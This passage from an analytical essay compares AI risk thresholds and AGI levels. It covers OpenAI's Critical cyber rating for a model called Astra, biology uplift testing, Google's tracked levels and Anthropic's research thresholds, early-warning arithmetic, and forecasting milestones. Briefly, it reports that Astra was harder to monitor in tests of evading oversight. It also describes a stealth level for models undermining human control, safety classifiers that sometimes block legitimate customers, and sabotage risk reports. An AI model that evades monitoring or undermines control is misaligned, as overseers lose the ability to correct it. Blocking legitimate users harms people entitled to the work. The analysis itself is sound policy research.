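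OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls, and some training and testing continued. A strict reader could say that OpenAI should have stopped everything until the new standard was complete, since on 18 August it said it had "defined and started implementing" the stronger requirements. The company could answer that it hadn't yet confirmed that Astra was at Critical, and that its policy requires only preparations and additional safeguards while a model seems likely to reach that level.

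The policy also didn't specify what would end the halt. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the policy before any of its models reached Critical. It announced a revision only on 18 August, eleven days after the Astra finding, and said the work was still to come. So the policy required OpenAI to act but left the company to decide, during the same few weeks, what protections would be enough.

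Even so, the finding was far more useful for deciding what to do than the AGI claim, which ruled out none of the options. It also led to a more practical debate, about whether the protections would work. Forlini notes that some people thought the added monitoring was insufficient, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* describes a discussion of whether OpenAI's training had made Astra harder to monitor. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight.

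### The dispute over the "AGI era"

The argument about AGI was mostly about what the word meant. Part of the evidence for Brockman's claim was Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the games, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In its standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, Astra scored 62.7 percent. With OpenAI's own features for carrying its reasoning from one step to the next, Astra scored 99.9 percent and used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of the levels.

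ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the result a major milestone, but adds "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When ARC Prize launched the test, it said a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is more open-ended. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* focuses mainly on the gap between the two scores. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test.

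TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* pointed out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of such work.

Researchers objected to the claim on broader grounds. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told the Australian magazine Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, said no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge the claim against. But Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that AGI had arrived. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but also said it was "sort of" here. When asked how significant a declaration would be, he said it didn't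 matter.

"AGI era" is short and memorable, which helps people communicate it, but they can't correctly repeat a claim when its supporters and critics disagree about what it means. In this case, the narrow cyber threshold was probably better both for being understood and for settling what to do, because journalists could look up what it meant.

This isn't quite a fair test of AGI scales. OpenAI designed its five levels to avoid this kind of dispute. According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, Altman said in January 2025 that some people would call each of the five levels AGI, and that the hope was to have "more specific grounding" than a yes-or-no question. Brockman spoke of an era, not a level. Critics could have checked a statement that Astra had reached level 4, or Expert on Google DeepMind's scale, but it still wouldn't have required OpenAI to do anything.

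### Whether narrow thresholds settle enough

Narrow thresholds are much easier to apply to cyberattacks than to biology, because testers can quickly check whether a model has broken into a computer. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models were in a "zone of ambiguity" on biology. They passed most of the company's quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from helping a beginner do it.

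The direct way to find out is a wet-lab trial, an uplift trial in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive one, but the results were ambiguous. One reason is that more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends, so its results describe a model that is no longer the main concern.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which describes the largest public randomised trial of this kind, has the same problem. It appeared in February 2026 but measured help from mid-2025 models. Earlier hands-on studies were rare and either had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks.

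Size is as much of a problem as speed. Suppose that 10 percent of beginners can complete a task without AI, and that a model doubles this to 20 percent. With the usual conventions (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect), the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. This comes to 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16)/0.01, or 196 people in each group. A trial with ten participants could easily miss a model that doubles the success rate. And even a clear result would leave open whether doubling counts as "significant" help, which Anthropic's threshold requires but doesn't quantify.

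OpenAI has similar trouble with biology. For its High threshold, it compares a model's scores on four tests with experts' scores. Astra often refuses to answer such questions, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also gives a cautious upper estimate that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Expert benchmark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
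| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra beats the experts on three tests if refusals count as correct, but only on two if they don't. OpenAI also thinks the third and fourth tests may have become too easy to be informative, and is considering retiring them. Without them, Astra would beat the experts on one of the two remaining tests and not on the other. OpenAI therefore treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and says that wet-lab studies may change this conclusion. It used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set provisional passing scores on three new tests for the Critical threshold, and says that setting them was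 difficult.

The second premise still holds. The right safeguard depends on the domain and the people involved, even when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. The objection applies to the assumption that naming the right domain is enough to make a threshold actionable. A threshold also needs a test that can give a clear answer in time.

Both companies applied their biology safeguards as a precaution even though the results were uncertain. A cautious rule like this works because each company controls its own models, but it does much less to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and competitors to act too, but it reports that its internal uncertainty made for "a weak external case". Thresholds have therefore been more useful for deciding what a company does with its own models than for getting the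 outside agreement Anthropic most wanted.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* raises a second doubt, about whether the rules bind anyone, and calls OpenAI's policy "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By the paper's count, the policy requests evaluation of a small minority of AI risks and requires none. It allows the chief executive to release dangerous models on his own authority, especially if other developers have done so, and only asks a board committee to hold him accountable.

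The policy's text supports much of this. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold requires "holistic judgment". An internal safety group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can reject. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

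With Astra, however, OpenAI followed its policy at least in outline, and reported that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This single case, in the weeks after an embarrassing break-in, doesn't refute a paper about what the policy guarantees, but it does show that a threshold can influence a company without legally binding it.

### Whether people understood "Critical"

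OpenAI's policy makes its six thresholds easier to explain to a wide audience by using the same two words in each of its three domains. "High" means that a model significantly increases existing ways of causing severe harm. "Critical" means that it poses a meaningful risk of a new way of causing severe harm, with no ready precedent. Readers can therefore understand all six thresholds by learning two definitions and three domains.

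The Astra coverage suggests that this works fairly well. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), written for people who work in education, correctly explained both the threshold and the restrictions that came with it. Of eight news stories that explained or mentioned the level, seven connected it to cyberattack: those by Campus Technology, Forlini and the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi, Fortune's report of 18 August, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, and the Axios stories of 7 August and 3 September. The exception was the Axios story of 19 August, which did not name a domain in the sentence that explained OpenAI's slowdown and mentioned the "critical" threshold. The sample is small and was not chosen at random.

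Three of the eight changed the meaning in another way. Fortune wrote that Astra presented a "Critical" cybersecurity *risk*, Mathrubhumi wrote of a risk threshold, and The Next Web used "risk" in its headline. OpenAI's levels describe capability, meaning what a model could do without safeguards, while risk also depends on the safeguards. The difference matters because OpenAI released the model. Releasing a model with critical capability may be reasonable if it has strong protections, but releasing one that poses a critical risk sounds reckless. The mistake is partly understandable, since OpenAI's first policy, in 2023, used these words for levels of risk.

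The Next Web also wrote that every earlier model was at High, but OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyberattack in February 2026. Using the same two level names across domains makes it easy to forget that most models never reached either.

Some of the stories hint that readers may have taken "Critical" as a general rating of how dangerous Astra was. In the story that left out the domain, Axios interpreted a post by Altman as a signal that Astra was showing signs of *misalignment*, or acting against its intended goals. But OpenAI's finding was about the model's skill at cyberattack, and its later tests found that Astra stayed within its limits better than Sol did. An earlier Axios story, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), used the delay to discuss the dangers of making AI systems more powerful in general.

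But the break-in at Hugging Face was in the news at the same time and was a good reason for general alarm. OpenAI had responded to the two events with overlapping measures. News stories also don't show what readers remembered a week later. It would help to survey readers on whether Astra is more dangerous in biology than OpenAI's previous models. The system card puts Astra at High in biology and attributes most of the jump in some of its test scores to safety training. Readers who answer yes because Astra is "Critical" are treating a cyber threshold as a general rating.

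### An AGI level with a contract attached

A general level can have serious consequences if people agree on them in advance. For years, the most important example was a clause in the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. In 2019 OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft, so the arrival of AGI would limit what Microsoft got. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, was pushing to remove the clause and had considered abandoning the deal.

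OpenAI and Microsoft had trouble defining AGI precisely enough for a contract, since the definition in OpenAI's charter leaves plenty to argue about. Willison (2026) traces their later attempts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under a 2023 agreement, later described by the technology site The Information, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems capable of earning the maximum profit due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

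Both solutions replaced the general idea with something narrower, the first with a sum of money and the second with particular people's judgement. To that extent, the clause is evidence for the tradeoff, because the companies could act on a general level only once they had added a more specific test.

The clause no longer exists. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports its removal. Brockman could therefore welcome reporters to the AGI era in September without affecting Microsoft's rights. Walsh still sees a commercial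 motive, saying that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

The clause shows that a general level can settle some decisions. A general level was enough there because the question of who may use OpenAI's technology didn't depend on whether the technology excelled at biology or at programming. The second premise is about safeguards, which do depend on the domain. A general level could also settle other decisions that don't depend on the domain, such as when a company must notify a government that it has a much more capable model.

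Attaching a consequence to a level also gave people a reason to interfere with the measurement. Fortune cites a *Wired* report that OpenAI staff had debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder for the company to declare AGI. Anthropic's worry about burdensome safeguards showed that safety thresholds have the same problem.

### What shared level names lose

OpenAI's combined design uses a few shared level names across separate domains. It is much better both at being understood and at settling what to do than the original argument implies. A headline can give just the level name and the domain, and readers can use the domain to find the right part of the policy. The design therefore works only as long as people keep the level name and the domain together.

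Without the domain, people would naturally describe a model by its highest level. Of the 27 possible profiles, 19 include at least one Critical, so "a Critical model" could have any of 19 combinations of abilities. This would bring back the single ladder, in which crossing any threshold raises the level. Astra's full profile is Critical in cyberattack, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. It takes only a few more words and shows that OpenAI did not find Astra to be a dangerous AI researcher, which a general rating would hide.

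Using the same word also makes different dangers look equal. OpenAI says Critical capability could lead to millions of deaths in biology and, in cyberattack, to a catastrophe from hacking military or industrial systems. In AI research, the danger is that new risks could emerge faster than people can oversee them. The shared name does little harm at Critical, where all three domains require the same response, but it does more at High, where they require different safeguards and the name alone doesn't identify them.

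The names also leave out who might cause the harm. In biology, High covers help for beginners and Critical mainly covers help for experts, so moving up a level changes the kind of attacker as well as the size of the danger. A security official deciding whom to watch would need the full definition.

The names also don't show how sure the company is. Astra is Critical in cyberattack because OpenAI found strong evidence, and High in biology because OpenAI couldn't confidently rule that level out. The same system card lists the two ratings side by side. A label such as "High (precautionary)" would fix this and still be easy to read. It would also help outsiders see which findings are strong enough to support demands on the rest of the industry, which was Anthropic's difficulty with biology.

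Finally, companies use the same words differently. Google's Critical Capability Levels include thresholds similar to OpenAI's High. A reader who learned the word "critical" from the Astra coverage might hear that a Google model had reached a critical level in biology and think it far more dangerous than an OpenAI model rated High, even if both could give a beginner the same help.

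## Whether early-warning levels help risk thresholds

After only a few days of tests, OpenAI found that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It then had to define the protections while part of its work was paused. A warning a few months earlier would have given it time to prepare them. Developers have tried five kinds of early warning, and each commits them to something different.

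| Device | Example | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | Google DeepMind on cyberattack | assess how close the model is and write a response plan |
| Checkpoint | Anthropic on autonomy, 2024 | test more and prepare safeguards faster |
| Lower level | Google's Tracked Capability Levels, 2026 | apply a milder set of safeguards and reviews |
| Split threshold | Anthropic on AI research, 2025 | meet different requirements at each of two levels |
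| Acting as if the threshold were crossed | Anthropic and OpenAI on biology, 2025 | apply the full safeguards without proof that the model needs them |

### Alert thresholds

Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, said Google DeepMind would test its models often enough to get a warning before one reached a critical level. Google now does this with alert thresholds, which it sets "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. An alert threshold can combine test scores with expert judgement and other evidence.

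When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google works out how near the model is to the critical level and writes a response plan. Most plans will apply safeguards. But if Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may just move the alert threshold.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the early-warning level for cyberattack, followed by Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard hacking challenges in Google DeepMind's first test set, but couldn't complete any of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Together, the results show that the model is getting close to the critical level but still has some way to go. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was below that level and kept its safeguards in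 place.

The alert for CBRN weapons is harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached it, and Google DeepMind at first couldn't rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it hadn't. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, even though it scored significantly higher on a set of biology tests and about the same on a virology test.

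In the meantime, Google DeepMind had changed its method. Where it had previously looked mainly at a model's abilities, it now tried to estimate the extra harm the model would cause in the real world. The change is sensible, but an outsider who saw the alert go off for one model and not for the next could wrongly conclude that the danger had fallen. Google DeepMind still kept its biological safeguards as a precaution.

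### Anthropic's autonomy checkpoint

In October 2024 Anthropic changed its threshold for self-copying models from a trigger for the ASL-3 safeguards to a *checkpoint*. If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would not have to add any new safeguards.

An alert threshold is set below one particular critical level, whereas Anthropic's checkpoint marked an ability that could contribute to several dangers but that the company no longer considered dangerous enough by itself. A checkpoint like this suits an ability that testers can measure but can't yet connect to a specific harm. Anthropic was testing autonomy with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, a much more concrete standard than whether a model "significantly helps" someone make a weapon.

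A checkpoint that turns out to be unnecessary adds little burden. But a company can easily claim to have met one, because outsiders can hardly tell whether it has sped up work it was already doing. Anthropic's 2026 policy has no checkpoint.

### Google's Tracked Capability Levels

Google added two Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026, to find what Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, call "potential less extreme risks" sooner. (They added the explanation to their 2025 article when the levels came in.)

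The first is for CBRN weapons, and a model reaches it when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm. At the critical level, the model's help to the same people adds to the expected harm at a severe scale.

The second level concerns what a model could do against its own developer through stealth and situational awareness. Situational awareness means finding out and using details of the setting the model runs in, and stealth means getting around basic oversight. A model reaches this level when it has enough of both that, without extra safeguards, Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

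| Requirement | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Google reviews the remaining risk before releasing the model | yes | yes |
| The review includes a safety case | no | yes |
| Google recommends a specific level of security for the weights | no, security need only be adequate | yes |
| Google sets an alert threshold below it | no | yes |

Google must also periodically review high-risk internal uses of a model at the stealth level. If it finds the internal risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make its abilities dangerous.

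Frontier Risk welcomes the tracked levels and recommends that other companies consider something similar, but it criticizes their definitions. Google doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm, though that is the only difference between the two CBRN levels. The stealth level, which Frontier Risk considers arguably the most important to get right, is also vaguely defined.

Google could easily fix the first problem with numbers, for example by setting the threshold for significant harm at fifty deaths, the figure in New York's law, and for severe harm at thousands, as OpenAI does. The second is harder to fix. Gemini 3 Pro passed three of Google DeepMind's eleven tests for situational awareness and one of its four for stealth, but the policy doesn't specify how many passes would put a model at the tracked level.

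Google DeepMind already uses the new levels. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against tracked and critical levels for CBRN weapons and loss of control, but only against critical levels for cyberattack and manipulation. A model that gives hackers moderate help therefore has no tracked cyberattack level to reach, though it may still trigger the alert.

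### Anthropic's split threshold for AI research

In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI research threshold in two. A model would cross the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It would cross the upper one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute.

At the lower level, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how the company had dealt with them. People generally understood the upper level to require protecting the model's weights from state-backed thieves, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account by Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the policy.

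The split lasted eleven months. In February 2026, when it was already becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached the lower threshold, Anthropic replaced both thresholds with one, which Williams and Freund trace to the old definition of AI R&D-5, the higher of the two. Anthropic dropped its commitment to the affirmative case at the same time.

Anthropic has also raised the remaining threshold slightly. The April version of its policy counted a doubling in the pace of AI progress if the trend "could lead" to still faster progress, and the July version changed this to "seems likely to lead". The July version also requires the pace to be double the fastest that Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

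Anthropic still gives misalignment some early attention, but no longer ties that attention to a defined level of research ability. Its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers much of what the affirmative case was for, and a model can cross it well before it can replace a research team. The regular Risk Reports must also discuss misalignment.

Karnofsky's account also suggests why the upper half of the split worked badly. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the upper thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to build the required protections by then without something close to a pause. This gave Anthropic more reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions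 as a result.

He concludes that requirements motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable. This is a reason to add an intermediate level with requirements a company could meet in a year. Anthropic instead moved its achievable goals into the Frontier Safety Roadmap, where they don't depend on any capability threshold.

### Acting as if the threshold were crossed

A developer can also get earlier protection without adding a level by applying safeguards when testers can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, even if they can't show that it is above.

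Some AI developers apply safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model has reached a risk threshold. Anthropic did this for biology in May 2025. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and it applied the same rule to Astra for cyberattack in August 2026. Google DeepMind formally labels such models "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (Critical Capability Level) and applies safeguards to them.

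The length of the uncertainty depends heavily on the domain. For Astra it lasted 25 days, until OpenAI confirmed that the model was at Critical. According to Karnofsky, the uncertainty about biology had already lasted more than nine months after the ASL-3 decision. He is unsure whether the safeguards were worth the effort. Building them involved many parts of the company, and the classifiers sometimes block legitimate customers.

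Karnofsky thinks the mistake was expecting a single "risk line" to both protect people in time and persuade governments to act. A company may be unable to prove its AI is safe long before it can prove the AI is dangerous.

If Karnofsky is right, a policy could mark both points. At the earlier one the company would apply its own safeguards, and at the later one it would publish the evidence and ask governments and competitors to respond. This would add a level with a clear purpose, though he doesn't propose it. He expects the earlier situation to last a long time, and warns that a company that paused alone then would mostly seem to be "crying wolf".

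### When an added level helps

An added level is useful only if the developer acts differently when a model reaches it, if tests can distinguish models at that level from those just above and below it, and if the developer tests often enough to find a model while it is at that level.

Google's tracked level for CBRN weapons changes what the company must do, but testers will struggle to tell which level a model has reached because there is no stated difference between significant and severe harm. If Google raises an alert threshold whenever a model reaches it, that threshold could meet both of the other conditions and still change nothing.

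A hypothetical example shows how demanding the testing conditions are. Suppose a developer measures ability by the longest task a model can usually complete, timed by how long a skilled person would take. Its main threshold is 16 hours, and its warning level is 8 hours. Each test result can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Ability doubles every 3.6 months, the rate METR estimated in November 2026, and the developer tests every six months.

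A model whose true ability is 8 hours can score anywhere from 4 to 16, and one whose true ability is 16 hours can score from 8 to 32. The ranges overlap between 8 and 16, which is the entire warning zone. If a model scores 11 hours, its true ability could be anywhere from 5.5 to 22, so it may be below the warning level or already past the main threshold.

The warning level also doesn't help a developer that applies its full safeguards whenever it can't rule out that a model has reached the risk threshold. A model that scores 8 hours or more could have a true ability of 16 hours, so the developer would have to apply those safeguards at a score of 8, which is also the score that triggers the warning.

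Even perfect tests can miss the growth from 8 hours to 16 if they are too far apart. That growth takes 3.6 months, and the tests are six months apart. If the timing is random, there is a 40 percent chance that no test falls in that period. In six months ability grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, so a model at 6 hours on one test would be at about 19 on the next.

To be sure of a warning before the model passes 16 hours, the developer has to allow for growth between tests and for a score that is half the true figure. The warning level must therefore be no higher than

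16 / (2 × growth between tests).

The lower an early-warning level is, the longer before the risk threshold a model can trigger it. A model whose score is twice its true ability triggers it earliest.

| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Highest reliable warning level | Earliest it could go off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.5 hours | 13 months ahead |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 4.5 hours | 10 months ahead |
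| 1 month | 1.2 times | 6.6 hours | 8 months ahead |

A warning at 8 hours would be fully reliable only if the developer tested continuously. In every row, measurement error accounts for about seven months of the earliest possible lead, so making the tests more accurate would help more than running them more often. The developer also needs time to respond, so if the safeguards take four months to build, the warning level for six-monthly tests drops from 2.5 hours to about 1.2.

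Real development is less regular than this, because a new model can arrive with a large jump in ability that a fixed schedule of tests would miss. Google partly deals with this by checking for big changes in ability after each later stage of training, which should catch a jump sooner than testing at fixed intervals. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, but must publish a separate analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed.

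### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic once tried to fix the size of the safety margin in advance. Its 2023 policy called for tests strict enough that a model that passed should still be safe if Anthropic increased its effective compute sixfold. Since the company planned to test again after every fourfold increase, it would have had a factor of 1.5 left for mistakes.

The logic is the same as in the invented example, but Anthropic measured its margin in effective compute, while the danger depends on what a model can do. To use the margin, testers had to predict what a model would be able to do with six times as much compute, and they couldn't. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, and had relied on observation and rough predictions.

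It thought this posed little risk while abilities were improving fairly smoothly, but accepted that it might need numerical predictions later. It then replaced the sixfold rule with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model, saying that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

The failure is evidence against precise margins more than against margins in general. Anthropic's 2024 policy still required it to make a case that each model was sufficiently far from every threshold. The policy gave up a number that outsiders could have checked, though a rule that is hard to meet honestly isn't much use to them either.

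### Easier triggers

Anthropic had more success with a trigger that was easy to observe. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, because AI R&D-4 was becoming hard to rule out. It published the first report, for Opus 4.6, in February 2026.

These reports provided much of what the affirmative case requires before anyone had decided that a model had crossed the threshold. They also meet all three conditions reasonably well. The trigger has its own response, which is less burdensome than a pause. Comparing a new model with Opus 4.5 is much easier than deciding whether it could replace an entry-level researcher, although people can still disagree about what "clearly" means. Anthropic makes the comparison whenever it releases a frontier model, so a model can't pass the trigger unnoticed between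 scheduled tests.

Because the trigger is a simple comparison with Opus 4.5, it will soon stop distinguishing between new frontier models, which will all be clearly more capable, and the reports will become a routine duty. This may not matter much for a safety report, but it would if the response were burdensome, such as a delay to each release.

Anthropic still seems interested in adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger milder versions of the same safeguards. It mentions the idea in both the April and July 2026 versions of its policy, but had not added any such thresholds by July.

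The policy does have something similar in its rules for Risk Reports, which must cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A company can check how it is using a model far more easily than it can estimate how much the model is speeding up AI progress.

### A comparison with terrorism alerts

The US government has twice changed the number of levels in its terrorism alerts. In 2002 it introduced five colours, from green for a low risk through blue, yellow and orange to red. In nine years, the national level was never green or blue. For air travel, the level stayed at orange from August 2006 until the system ended. Federal agencies had protective measures to match the colours, but most people had nothing different to do on an orange day than on a yellow one.

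In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded threat levels with two kinds of alert. An "elevated" alert warned of a credible threat, and an "imminent" alert warned of one that was also specific and about to happen. Each alert was to describe the threat, advise people what to do and expire on a set date.

The new definitions were much clearer, but the department issued no alerts under them for more than four years. Officials worried about attacks by people acting alone, but they rarely knew of a specific plot that an alert could describe. In December 2015 the department added a bulletin for general trends and developments, and issued the first one the same month.

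The colours failed mainly because they didn't tell the public what to do. A permanent orange also resembles Google DeepMind's cyber alert, which stayed on for three models in a row. The two-level system then had no level for the cases in between. The department covered those cases with a written explanation, much as Anthropic did with its sabotage reports, so it didn't have to decide exactly where an intermediate level began.

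The comparison is limited because the department was warning millions of people about an enemy's plans, whereas a developer is mostly warning itself about a model that it can test and restrict. An intermediate level is easier to use in a safety policy because the organisation that issues the warning also controls the response.

### The case against more levels

An extra level brings extra false alarms. In the invented example, a reliable warning could come more than a year before the model reached the threshold, and any safeguards that came with it would burden users for all of that time. Staff might also learn to ignore the warnings. A less burdensome response, such as further testing or a written report instead of restrictions on users, makes these problems easier to tolerate, but it also protects people less if the danger turns out to be real.

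Each level also adds text that a company can interpret or rewrite and that outsiders have to monitor. Google's two tracked levels use the word "significant" without defining it, and they include a test for undermining human control that has no pass mark. Anthropic has revised the definition of its single automated research threshold twice in a few months. If it had kept two thresholds, outsiders would have had to follow changes to both and to the boundary between them.

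The most serious objection is that a company can apply a mild level in place of a strict one. Suppose Google has a model near the border between the two CBRN levels. The model needs a safety case and a higher standard of security only if staff decide that the possible harm is severe rather than significant. They can choose "significant" and still say that they have followed the policy and applied safeguards. Without a tracked level, they could avoid the strict response only by saying that the model had reached no level at all, which might be harder to defend in public.

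There is no evidence that Google has done this. But the temptation is similar to the pressure Karnofsky describes at Anthropic, and it is stronger when one response is much more burdensome than the other.

A developer can reduce the problem by combining the mild level with a rule of treating a model as having reached the critical level if testers can't rule that out. Google DeepMind's 2025 report describes such a rule, and if the company applies it consistently, a model on the border gets the strict response. The mild level would then apply only to models that testers can show are below the critical level. In the invented example, those models score under 8 hours, so the developer would have to set its warning level even lower.

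## Whether finer steps help AGI scales

An extra threshold in a safety policy is useful only if it triggers its own response. An AGI scale doesn't prescribe responses, so a new level between Competent and Expert would have to be useful in some other way.

Finer steps could separate systems that now share a level. If Genewein and colleagues are right, the chatbots of 2023 and the far stronger models of June 2026 are both at the Emerging level. Finer steps could also help people date progress during the years between one level and the next. Forecasters would probably gain most, because they could check a prediction about a nearby step within months.

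The drawback of finer steps is a longer list. Most people can learn OpenAI's five level names, from Chatbots to Organizations, but few would learn fifteen. Any finer scale should therefore be judged on whether two informed people would place the same system at the same point and whether a newcomer could repeat the result correctly.

People disagree even about coarse levels. When Jensen Huang wrote that AGI had arrived with Astra, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the business research firm Forrester, put Astra at the first of Forrester's own four stages, "competent", which requires a system to work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Google DeepMind uses the same word for a much more demanding level, Competent AGI.

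### Milestones between the broad levels

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a series of milestones on the way to superintelligence. The first is Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

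*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two later steps. At Superhuman AI Researcher, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

Only TED-AI would be a general level on Google DeepMind's scale, near the top. The other two describe one line of work, and Superhuman AI Researcher closely resembles Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The added detail makes these two more like a risk domain in a safety policy than a level on an AGI scale.

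In their 10 November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028. Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. They converted this into an AI speed-up of about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent.

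Their model thus failed a test within three months, long before anyone could check its date for superintelligence. The test used a number, the pace of progress, rather than a milestone. Numbers were also more informative when Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reviewed the original scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They calculated that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75 percent. They could report only that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

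Two informed people could easily disagree about whether a company had reached one of these milestones. Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher both depend on what a company would choose if it had to give up either its people or its AI, and no company faces that choice. The best evidence is also private. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

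The definitions would help newcomers more than the abbreviations would. "They would sooner lose their engineers than their AI" is easy to repeat, but a careless listener may think a company has fired its engineers.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On its own five-level list, this would fall somewhere around Agents and Innovators. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI announced in early September that it had met the goal by its own metrics. OpenAI defined the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". By March 2028, it aims to have an automated AI researcher that would set its own research questions and need less supervision.

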